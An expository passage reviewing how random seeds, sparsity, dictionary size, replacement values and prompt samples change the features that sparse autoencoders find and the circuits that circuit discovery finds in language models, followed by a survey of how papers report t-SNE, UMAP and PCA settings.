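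Descriptions of unstable features were mostly about spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while those of stable features were more often about phrases, grammar or meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

This makes instability less worrying for someone who wants to know what usually drives a model's predictions. Someone looking for a rare behaviour has less reason to be reassured, because a feature that matters in one text in a million hardly affects the average error on ordinary text.

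Stability also varied by type of autoencoder. In the table, explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's activity that the reconstruction captures.

| Type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
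| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU autoencoders were by far the most reproducible but reconstructed the activity least accurately, so tuning for either reproducibility or reconstruction will tend to worsen the other. More training data didn't eliminate unstable features in TopK autoencoders. Their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

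Gerasimov and colleagues got a better compromise by combining runs. They pooled the features from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and briefly trained the combined autoencoder. It reconstructed the activity about as well as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features, but making it requires training several others first.

### Different axes for the same plane

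A feature can fail to reappear even when the second autoencoder captures the same information. Suppose one surveyor records positions in a field by distance east and north of the gate, and another by distance north-east and north-west of it. A tree that the first surveyor records as 3 metres east and 4 metres north is 4.95 metres north-east and 0.71 metres north-west for the second. The surveyors have no axis in common, but both locate the tree exactly, and nothing about the field makes either pair of axes the true one.

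North-east has a cosine of 0.71 with both north and east, so it would just pass the 0.7 test. With more dimensions, the cosine can be lower. A direction midway between three perpendicular axes has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so the test would count it as missing even though it is an exact combination of the three axes.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could produce unstable features by building a synthetic model with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 pointed in general directions and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each artificial input was the sum of eight features. TopK autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. The features they learned in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing with another seed and matched the true ones poorly, although the autoencoders recovered the plane itself much better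 than chance.

The unstable features in GPT-2 show signs of the same thing. The main directions they occupied in one run also accounted well for the unstable features in other runs. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one autoencoder worked nearly as well on another.

In GPT-2, however, the unstable features occupy much more than a plane. By a measure of effective dimension, they filled about 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions (59% to 65%), compared with about 620 for the stable features. Any 450 of the 768 dimensions would capture 59% of a random direction's squared length on average, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues present the synthetic model as one possible mechanism and don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

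### Good scores from different features

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much training data an autoencoder needs. They trained four types of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They separately measured functional behaviour, such as how well the model predicts text from the reconstruction, and how many features matched the reference.

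Results on the two measures differed greatly. On Gemma-2-2B, a BatchTopK autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens came within 0.007 of the reference on a prediction score where 1 means no loss from using the reconstruction, but only 2.2% of its features matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's rule. The matching share rose to 17% at 25 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU autoencoders, it rose from 28% at 5 million tokens to 47% at 50 million.

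Many of the features that failed the test had a recognisable partner. At 5 million tokens, pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK features. But this agreement doesn't guarantee that the two features mean the same thing. In one moderately similar pair from the ReLU autoencoders, the small-data feature responded to medical words and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

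These figures compare small-data runs with a large-data run, so they do not measure agreement between seeds. They may overstate it, because the runs may have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, both latents have the same position in their runs' lists of latents, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the starting weights differed.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a run on part of the data and a run on all of it will find the same features if there is enough data. One condition is that every best solution contains the same features. This condition fails for a plane with no preferred axes, however much data is used.

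Choosing training tokens whose activity was as varied as possible, rather than choosing them at random, led to higher scores for automatic descriptions in 79% of comparisons but made reconstruction worse. An autoencoder's training data and how researchers sampled it are therefore part of its settings.

A convincing description is not good evidence that a feature is reproducible, or even that the model has learned anything. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Some of the features still had high detection scores, presumably because even a random network responds differently to different tokens, but few of them reappeared across seeds.

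### When the sparsity level is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct number of active latents and that using fewer corrupts the features. Researchers often treat sparsity instead as a trade-off, in which fewer active latents make the result easier to read but the reconstruction less accurate.

For example, suppose "country" and "North America" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and ten tokens contain at least one of them: four like "France" (country only), four like "Canada" (both) and two like "Toronto" (North America only). The autoencoder has two latents but may use only one per token. If its latents match the two true directions, it reconstructs the tokens like "France" and "Toronto" perfectly but misses one of the two directions in each token like "Canada", for a squared error of 1 per token and 4 in total.

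If a blend pointing midway between the two directions replaces the "North America" latent, it reconstructs "Canada" perfectly and "Toronto" with an error of 0.5, so the total error falls to 1. Training would therefore produce the blend. If the autoencoder can use two latents per token, the true directions give no error. The blend still gives a total error of 1, because latents can only add and reconstructing "Toronto" exactly would require subtracting "country".

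Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in an artificial dataset with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned all of them correctly. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had 4.88. A researcher using the standard comparison, reconstruction at equal sparsity, would therefore choose the trained autoencoder over the correct one.

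When L0 was too low, every latent took on part of any feature that tended to occur with its own, and a negative part of any feature that tended not to. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a small negative amount of a "Harry Potter" feature. When L0 was too high, the autoencoder also blended features but still learned many correctly. Starting training with L0 too high and lowering it to 11 gave the right features, but starting too low and raising it did not.

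The correct L0 isn't known for a real language model, and there may not be a single one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking at the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions. Blended latents share some features, so their directions are less perpendicular and the average is higher. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best at an L0 of about 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

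In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the measure was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, so it could rule out very low values but not pick a precise one. In another layer, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. The approach assumes that the model's concepts are separate directions, but some research has found concepts that are not, such as days of the week, which are arranged in a circle.

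Seed agreement alone may be a poor guide to choosing sparsity. In GPT-2, lowering *k* from 80 to 32 raised the share of stable features from 50% to 62%. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, training moves away from the true features from any starting point. Different seeds could therefore agree on the same incorrect blends of features, and an analyst who relied only on agreement could set *k* too low.

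### How dictionary size splits and merges features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that an autoencoder with more latents adds features that a smaller one missed and also rearranges the existing ones. They compared eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on layer 8 of GPT-2.

One study added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one and checked whether reconstruction improved. If it did, the latent carried information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If reconstruction got worse, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information, and the added latent duplicated it. Latents whose closest match in the smaller autoencoder had a cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to improve reconstruction. By this cutoff, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder were new.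 One of these, which responded to the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart among the 768 latents of the smallest autoencoder.

Other latents were more specific versions of old ones. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, a latent for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) split into three in a larger autoencoder: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. A count of "features about base64" therefore depends on the dictionary size.

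Features can also merge as the dictionary grows. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder could learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and would use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger one could learn nine latents, one for each combination, and would use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined latents, even though none of them represents "blue" or "square" alone.

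Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first to look for latents that were combinations of more basic ones. It described 49,152 latents as combinations of 2,304 more basic ones, using about four for each. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The decomposition captured only 55% of the variation in the directions, so it missed much of what distinguishes the original latents.

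The effect of size on seed agreement is less consistent, so a result for one size and layer may not hold for another. Paulo and Belrose found lower overlap between seeds in larger dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of a version of Pythia.

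Size also affects sparsity. With the same penalty, Leask and colleagues' smallest autoencoder used 35 latents per token and their largest used 44. Anyone who reports a ReLU autoencoder's penalty should therefore also report the resulting L0. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of basic features, and advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

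### What the list can support

If changing the seed replaces more than half the latents, it is hard to call them "the model's features". On a strict reading, a latent that appears in only one run is a product of that run until someone shows otherwise. Paulo and Belrose favour a milder reading, in which the list of latents is one useful way to divide up the model's activity, and other lists may be equally useful.

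The milder reading is enough for many practical claims. Suppose a researcher reports that a latent responds to Supreme Court citations, and that switching it off makes the model worse at completing them. Another seed might produce no such latent, but both observations would still be true. Readers need to know exactly which autoencoder she used, ideally from its published weights. Without those, they need the model and layer, along with the autoencoder's type, dictionary size, L0, training data and seed.

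Under the strict reading, a researcher needs more evidence to claim that the model itself has a distinct feature for citations. She would need to show that the latent returns under other seeds, and state how many seeds she tried, the matching rule and the cutoff. Proposals for reporting include cross-seed agreement partly for this reason. She should also vary the dictionary size and sparsity, because a blend of two concepts can reappear under every seed. If the individual latents change but the region they occupy does not, she can still claim that the model uses that region, provided she reports its number of dimensions and compares it with random regions of the same size.

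Claims that a model lacks a feature are the hardest to support. Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. But an auditor who finds no latent for deception in one autoencoder cannot conclude that the model doesn't represent deception. A deception latent might appear with another seed or a larger dictionary, or deception might already be part of a latent that combines several concepts and that the auditor labelled as something else.

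## How thresholds and data samples change the circuit found in a model

A sparse autoencoder lists features that a model may represent, but it doesn't show how the model gets from those features to an answer. Circuit discovery tries to show this by finding a small set of components and connections that can carry out one behaviour by itself. Most researchers build circuits from the model's own components, though some use autoencoder features. The search involves at least five settings, and each can change which connections the circuit includes.

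### How circuit discovery works

A typical language model has attention heads, which move information between words, and feedforward blocks, which process it at each word. Each of these components can pass information to every later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many of these studies use, has 144 heads, 12 feedforward blocks and 32,491 connections.

The researcher first chooses a behaviour and some prompts that elicit it. The most popular choice is indirect object identification (IOI), where the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Each prompt has a corrupted version that lacks the information needed for the answer. It might contain three different names, for example, so that none of them is correct.

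She then scores each connection. The program runs the model on the normal prompt, replaces the signal on one connection, and records how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" changes. If the lead for "Mary" falls from 4 to 3.2, the connection scores 0.8 for that prompt. The final score is usually an average over many prompts.

Replacing the signal in each connection in turn takes tens of thousands of runs per prompt, so most researchers use an approximation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores at once by multiplying the change in each signal by the gradient of the output. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, much as integrated gradients does between a baseline and an input. ACDC, an older method, works backwards from the output and deletes a connection if replacing its signal changes the output by less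 than a threshold.

With edge attribution patching (EAP), the researcher keeps either the connections that score above a threshold or a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. She then tests this circuit by replacing the signals on all the other connections. If the answer "Mary" leads by 3 with the circuit alone and by 4 with the full model, the circuit's faithfulness is 75%.

| Setting | Common choices |
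|---|---|
| Replacement value | Zero; the average signal over many prompts; the signal from a corrupted prompt |
| Scoring formula | Exact replacement; EAP; EAP-IG |
| Threshold | A minimum effect; a fixed number of connections |
| Inputs | Sentence templates; number of prompts; how to corrupt them |
| Success measure | Share of the lead recovered; share of answers that match the full model's |

To compare two circuits, researchers usually compute the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If circuits of 10 and 12 connections share 8, they have 10 + 12 − 8 = 14 distinct connections between them, and the index is 8/14, or 0.57. Identical circuits have an index of 1. Two random circuits of 200 connections in GPT-2 small would have an average index of about 0.003, so even a low index can be far above chance.

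The index also falls when circuits differ in size. If a circuit of 10 connections lies entirely inside a circuit of 20, their index is only 0.5. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) therefore also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies in the larger. For IOI circuits found with different seeds, the median index was 0.53 but the median containment was 0.93.

### What replaces a removed signal

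*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists zero, the average and the signal from another input as the most common replacements. These replacements remove different things. Suppose a connection carries a value of 6 when the answer is the first name in the sentence and 4 when it is the second. Replacing the value with the average, 5, removes the information about which name is correct. Replacing it with 0 also removes the constant part, which later components may need to produce a name at all.

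In 2023, Wang and colleagues published an IOI circuit they had found by hand, with a reported faithfulness of 87%. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the outputs of whole components with averages at particular word positions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in other ways in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The score rose substantially when they replaced individual connections instead of whole components, and fell when they replaced signals at every word position. It also fell when they used signals from corrupted prompts instead of averages, but this difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Seven earlier studies they reviewed had each used a different combination.

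The score also depended on whether the leads were totaled before dividing or each prompt's percentage was calculated first and then averaged. If the full model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5, dividing the total leads gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging percentages also raised the score for the IOI circuit, and on a few prompts the score reached tens of thousands of percent.

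Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider these extreme scores largely harmless because they occurred mainly on prompts where the full model's effect was close to zero. Dividing by that effect turned a small gap into a huge percentage. This addresses the worry about individual prompts well, but it doesn't explain why the average score depends on the replacement value.

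Miller and colleagues explain that dependence with a tiny model compiled from a known program, which computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the characters' positions. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the connection's signal with one from another input changes nothing, and the connection appears unnecessary. Replacing the signal with zero destroys the position information, so the connection becomes essential. An earlier evaluation had used signals from other inputs to find the circuit but judged the result against the circuit that is correct for zero replacement. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for both steps, all three discovery methods they tested recovered the correct circuit perfectly. They conclude that the replacement value partly defines the task, so a faithfulness score is incomplete unless that value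 is reported with it.

Later studies confirm that the signal used to replace a removed connection also affects the search. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), at the same threshold, ACDC kept an average of 353 connections for IOI when it used signals from corrupted prompts and 2,195 when it used zeros. The circuits also changed with the arbitrary order in which ACDC visited the attention heads within a layer.

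### Resampling the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026, first released in 2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and measure how much that estimate varies. They test EAP-IG and related methods on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one trained to follow instructions. The tasks are IOI, subject-verb agreement, and Greater-Than, where the model must name a year later than the one in the prompt.

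They bootstrapped the original prompts, generated entirely new datasets, and paraphrased the existing prompts. Bootstrapping draws a new dataset from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They did this 100 times and ran the whole search on each dataset. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

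| Change | Error, all tasks | Jaccard index, all tasks | Error, without agreement task | Jaccard index, without agreement task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrases | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

The last two columns average the results for individual models and leave out subject-verb agreement, which was not paraphrased. Without that task, paraphrased prompts and new datasets lead to almost the same error. The agreement task also makes the bootstrap circuits look more stable than they are on other tasks. In GPT-2 small, its circuits had a perfect index of 1.00, but in a separate comparison seven of eight configurations returned a circuit with a single connection.

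Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than individual connections are to sampling noise, but the designs may also differ in other ways. For IOI in the basic Llama model, the error was 0.66 with bootstrap samples and 0.15 with new datasets, a larger gap than resampling alone would normally produce. A circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of prompts is also a poor explanation, whether or not it is stable. The result for IOI in GPT-2 small is more informative because the bootstrap circuits had an average error of 0.11, yet their average index was still only 0.67.

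Part of the variation comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, it was often larger than the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 10% of the mean. A threshold can turn such a small error into a change in the circuit. With a cutoff of 0.50, a connection that scores 0.52 on one sample and 0.48 on the next is included in the first circuit but not the second.

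More data and better scoring reduce this noise. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in image models became steadily more stable as the number of images increased. Wu and colleagues introduced a scoring formula called CEAP. Across samples of 1,000 prompts, its circuits overlapped about as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

Circuits can also vary because a setting changes the question being asked, as a new baseline does in integrated gradients. Méloux and colleagues also created corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the numbers that represent each word, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuits in GPT-2 small changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlap varied most at around 0.2. Different components may matter for small and large disturbances.

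The scoring and replacement settings also had a large effect. On Greater-Than in the instruction-trained Llama model, six of seven configurations had an error of 0.19 or 0.20. One of these six used average signals and produced a circuit with 28 connections. Another used signals from corrupted prompts, combined the scores with a median, and produced a circuit with 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, for an index of 0.086.

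### Why different circuits score equally well

Suppose ten connections each add 1 to Mary's lead over John. With only three of them, the lead is 3 instead of 10, but the model still outputs "Mary". Three connections can be chosen from ten in 120 ways, so 120 circuits of this size have zero error, and many pairs of them share no connections.

A stricter success measure would leave fewer possible circuits. If a circuit has to recover at least 90% of the lead, it needs nine of the ten connections, so any two such circuits share at least eight. Chen and colleagues observed a similar effect with a method called Edge Pruning. When they trained it only to get the IOI answers right, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.06. When they trained it to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 0.34.

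Real connections differ in size, and some push towards the wrong answer, but there are also far more ways to combine them. Chen and colleagues prove that circuits with little overlap can give the same answers if the contributions add up approximately linearly. They also looked for such circuits by running a second search that was penalised for reusing connections from the first. The two IOI circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and both answered every prompt correctly, but they shared only 96 connections, an index of 0.04. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46.

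These circuits may be less independent than the index suggests. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit, the rest of the model answered only 46% of prompts correctly, which is close to guessing. Yet it contained 93% of the second circuit, which had answered every prompt correctly by itself. Either some of the 96 shared connections are essential, or connections outside the second circuit interfere with it.

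A good score therefore supports the claim that a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour on the tested prompts, with the stated replacement value. It does not show that the circuit is the only one, since another with equal accuracy may use mostly different connections. A developer who disables a circuit to remove a harmful behaviour would have to test the full model afterwards, because other connections might still support the behaviour.

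### Whether a core persists

Circuits that differ may still share a small core, with only the less important connections varying. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for this in a simple copying task. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words of different frequency and repeating each search three times. The circuits looked different for rare and common words, but those found with one group of words generally worked on the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by the circuits for most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

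To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two separate rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished the two. Their results also depended on keeping only the selected connections. Keeping every outgoing connection from a selected component, as many studies do, could make a circuit's accuracy appear up to 85 percentage points higher.

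Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes the claim that different circuits do the same thing. He tried 15,840 combinations of seven settings for IOI in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits had an index of 0.04. By his measure of function, the circuits agreed barely more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, a third of the circuits had only ten connections while others had up to 10,000, and a ten-connection circuit paired with a 10,000-connection one cannot have an index above 0.001. Just over half of the circuits came from settings that used comprehensiveness, a success measure that tests whether removing the circuit harms the behaviour. A circuit can pass that test without being able to do the task on its own, which may explain part of the conflict with Makou and colleagues.

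Mahale's results on how settings change conclusions are harder to dismiss. He converted each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour takes place. The most common statement was that it takes place mainly in early layers, and the second most common was that it takes place mainly in late layers. Even among circuits of the same size, pairs of settings gave different locations 27% of the time. He studied only one model and one task.

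An analyst can test for a core directly by drawing many samples of prompts, repeating the search on each and counting how often each connection appears. The analyst then tests the most frequent connections by themselves on new prompts. The ten interchangeable connections would each appear in about 30% of the circuits, so no core would emerge. If all ten depended on an eleventh connection, the eleventh would appear in every circuit.

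When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings together on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, their 330 circuits together used only 464 of the 32,491 connections. Seven connections appeared in more than 70% of the circuits, but the researchers leave open whether these seven form a working core. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses selection frequency during the search itself, keeping only components that are likely enough to be selected and leaving out borderline ones. Its circuits for image classes had an average index of 0.97 across seeds. That consistency follows largely from the selection rule, and a different replacement value could still produce a different, equally consistent circuit.

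The choice of prompts can also create or hide a core. Chen and colleagues found a chain of three connections that answered 87% of IOI prompts correctly. When they banned all three, their search no longer found a circuit that worked well on the whole task. But IOI mixes prompts with the two names in different orders, and when they searched for a separate circuit for each order, they found ones that worked without any of the three connections.

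In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of subject-verb agreement templates whose circuits had almost no overlap. Circuits for variants of the same task may also fail to transfer. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two variants of a task about tracking which things belong together. On the second variant, that variant's own circuit had a faithfulness of 93% and the first variant's circuit had 39%, even though the two circuits overlapped moderately (Jaccard index 0.46). Resampling a mixed set of prompts would probably miss such differences, because each new sample contains roughly the same mixture. To find them, an analyst would have to resample each template separately and test each circuit on the other templates.

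## What published papers disclose about their settings

Readers can't test whether a result depends on its settings unless they know what the settings were. Three reviews of how researchers use maps and similar pictures in published work all comment on the settings that researchers leave out. None of the reviews was designed mainly to measure these omissions, so they provide less evidence about them than their sample sizes suggest.

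### Tools for inspecting machine learning models

Subramonyam and Hullman studied interactive visualization tools that help people understand or improve machine learning models. They began with 259 papers from an earlier survey covering 2010 to 2020 and added 155 from a keyword search of the same journals and conferences up to 2022. They kept a paper only if it presented an interactive visualization, stated design goals, explained how the tool could change some part of a model or its data, and included an evaluation. They then sampled 52 of the 76 remaining papers.

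Both authors read the same five papers to decide what to record, then divided the 52 papers between them and spent two to three hours on each. For each insight that a paper presented as an example of its tool's value, they noted the data, the model and any approximation behind the picture.

Of the 52 papers, 16 used projections such as t-SNE, and 12 used other dimensionality reduction, such as PCA or UMAP. A paper could be in both groups, so between 16 and 28 (31% to 54%) used at least one of these methods. Only two papers seemed to acknowledge that these methods can mislead, and both avoided them for that reason.

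Some authors disclosed only the values of their settings. Others also described how they tuned them, and others advised people adapting the tool on whether to reuse the values or the tuning process. The examples in this table are invented.

| What the authors provide | Example for a t-SNE map | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Values only | Perplexity 40 | Redraw the map, if she also knows the seed and software version |
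| Values and tuning process | Perplexity 40, chosen from five values because the known classes separated best | Give the separation less weight, because the authors selected for it |
| Advice to people adapting the tool | Perplexity 40 suited our 5,000 images, so repeat the comparison for other data | Decide whether to keep 40 for her own data |

A few papers only listed projections that could be used, without committing to one. Subramonyam and Hullman don't count the papers at any of these levels, so two papers or twenty might have described their tuning process. Only one person read each paper, apart from the five that were shared. The sample may also be better documented than the field as a whole, because it included only papers with stated goals and an evaluation.

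Papers can leave out the search for insights as well as the search for settings. All 52 papers supported their tools with case studies, but they generally did not explain how the insights in them were chosen. LSTMVis, which presents a tool for inspecting an older type of language model, was an exception. It reported that a large number of possible analyses were explored before the published ones were selected. A tool that gives three useful insights in three attempts is more dependable than one that gives three in fifty, but the published case studies could be identical. Only a couple of papers tested whether an insight was robust, for example by checking that it held for other data or another model architecture.

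### Unstated defaults in four sciences

Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, studied how papers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use the technique. A database search for the previous five years returned 52,141 papers. They discarded papers with five citations or fewer, drew 500 at random from each field, and kept the 930 whose full text they could easily download. Of these, 347 contained a picture of the reduced data. Four of the researchers each picked five papers per field at random, for a total of 80. They then removed nine that the database had assigned to the wrong field, which left 20 papers in biology, 20 in chemistry, 17 in business and 14 in physics, or 71 in all.

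Most of these papers named their software and described how the data had been prepared, but did not mention optional settings such as t-SNE's perplexity. Cashman and colleagues give no count here either. They attribute the omission to authors keeping the library's defaults, but add that some may have picked the settings that best fitted their hypotheses. Readers can't tell from the omission alone which of these happened.

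Unreported settings such as perplexity or neighbour count are mainly a problem in papers that used t-SNE, UMAP and similar methods, which were more common in biology and chemistry. PCA, by far the most common technique in the sample, has neither setting. Rescaling the columns before running PCA can change the map a lot, but most authors did describe this data preparation.

Some papers also omitted more basic information. The review's table of results lists no number of data points for at least 11 of the 71 papers, and no number of dimensions for 11 of the 20 biology papers. Even a reported perplexity is hard to interpret without the number of data points.

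Papers should report even the settings left at their defaults, because defaults change between software versions. Suppose a paper from 2021 contains a map of 24,000 cells, and its authors write only that they used t-SNE in scikit-learn. If they kept the defaults of the time, the program started from a random layout with a learning rate of 200. A reader who repeats the analysis with the defaults in version 1.2 or later gets a PCA start and a learning rate of 500. Her map could differ considerably from the published one, since the starting layout made a large difference in Kobak and Linderman's comparison. She couldn't tell whether the cause was the software version, a setting the authors had changed, or a mistake in preparing the data.

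Knowing the version would let a reader look up the defaults, but she would still have to assume that the authors had kept them. The size of the dataset may not help her check this. The sample includes a 2019 business paper with a t-SNE map of 21 items. t-SNE spreads each item's affinity over the other 20, so the perplexity cannot exceed 20, and scikit-learn's default of 30 is unattainable. But scikit-learn ran without an error in such cases at the time, so the authors could still have left the default in place. The sentence "We used the defaults of scikit-learn 1.1" would disclose both the version and the settings, although it would not show that the defaults suited the data.

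Unreported tuning is a particular concern in these fields because researchers most often used their maps to confirm a grouping they already knew. In one physics paper, researchers measured honeys with an electronic sensor, drew a PCA map of the results, and took the separation between honeys from different flowers as evidence that the sensor could tell them apart. This evidence would be weaker if they had adjusted the analysis until the groups separated.

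A chemistry paper on turmeric plants disclosed such a search. It reported that PCA did not clearly distinguish three species, and that a second method did. The second method was supervised, meaning it used the species labels to find the separation. The paper did not include the unsuccessful PCA map, but readers know that the first attempt failed and can treat the second more cautiously.

### Missing settings in visual analytics

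*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) surveys papers in visual analytics, the field that designs interactive graphics for data analysis. The team searched the field's main journals and conferences for papers published since 2008, the year t-SNE appeared. They found 312 and kept 136 that applied existing dimensionality reduction methods. Two coders independently recorded the methods in each paper, the tasks they were used for and the reasons given for choosing them. The coders' initial agreement was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and they resolved their differences in three rounds of discussion.

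t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. In 44% of the papers, the authors gave no reason for their choice of method. Some of the stated reasons were poor. For example, one paper described t-SNE as stable because its optimization is non-convex. A non-convex error has many separate dips in which a layout can get stuck, which is a reason to expect different maps from different starts.

Jeon and colleagues write that nearly all the papers omitted their settings and other configuration details, such as seeds. This is the strongest statement about disclosure in the three reviews, but they make it in passing and without giving a number. Settings were not among the three things the coders recorded, so the agreement figure doesn't apply to them. It is also unclear how many of the omissions came from papers that used only PCA, where there is less to report.

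The missing settings also limited the review. Jeon and colleagues wanted to know whether authors used maps for tasks the maps could support, which depends partly on settings such as perplexity. Since they rarely had those settings, they judged each paper by its choice of technique alone. For example, they counted any use of t-SNE to compare distances between clusters as misuse, regardless of its settings. They defend this by arguing that the technique matters more than any other factor.

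### Practitioners who tune by eye

Authors rarely report how they chose a setting, so Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who use these methods. Six were visual analytics researchers, whom they approached through papers in the review. They recruited the other six, who worked in fields such as chemistry, bioinformatics and signal processing, from a local university and through referrals.

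Eight of the 12 had tuned t-SNE or UMAP by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or attractive, with well-separated classes or clusters. Four had tuned settings without understanding their effects, though Jeon and colleagues do not say whether these four were among the eight. Five had difficulty choosing a final map because the results varied so much with the settings, and three of those five were unsure how to set them properly.

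Jeon and colleagues call this cherry-picking. Their participants' accounts are the most direct evidence of the practice in the three reviews, because the participants were describing their own behaviour. Choosing the final map by how well its clusters separate is a problem when a reader will take the separation as a finding. Trying several settings is not wrong in itself, and Wattenberg and colleagues had to do so to show how perplexity affects t-SNE.

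Suppose a dataset has no groups, but one map in ten shows some anyway. An analyst who draws a single map has a 10% chance of seeing false groups. If she draws 20 independent maps and keeps the one with the clearest groups, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Maps drawn at different perplexities are not fully independent, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a reader who sees only the final map and its perplexity cannot estimate it.

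### Why guidance has changed little

Wattenberg and colleagues published a guide to using t-SNE in 2016, and a similar guide to UMAP followed in 2019. When Jeon and colleagues excluded papers older than these guides, they found a similar pattern of misuse, which gives little sign that the guides solved the problem. However, their comparison concerns unsuitable tasks rather than missing settings, and it can't show how authors would have behaved without the guides.

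To find out why, they interviewed eight specialists in dimensionality reduction who had written papers on its misuse. They concluded from both sets of interviews that this happens because many practitioners don't know how to use the methods properly and have little motivation to learn.

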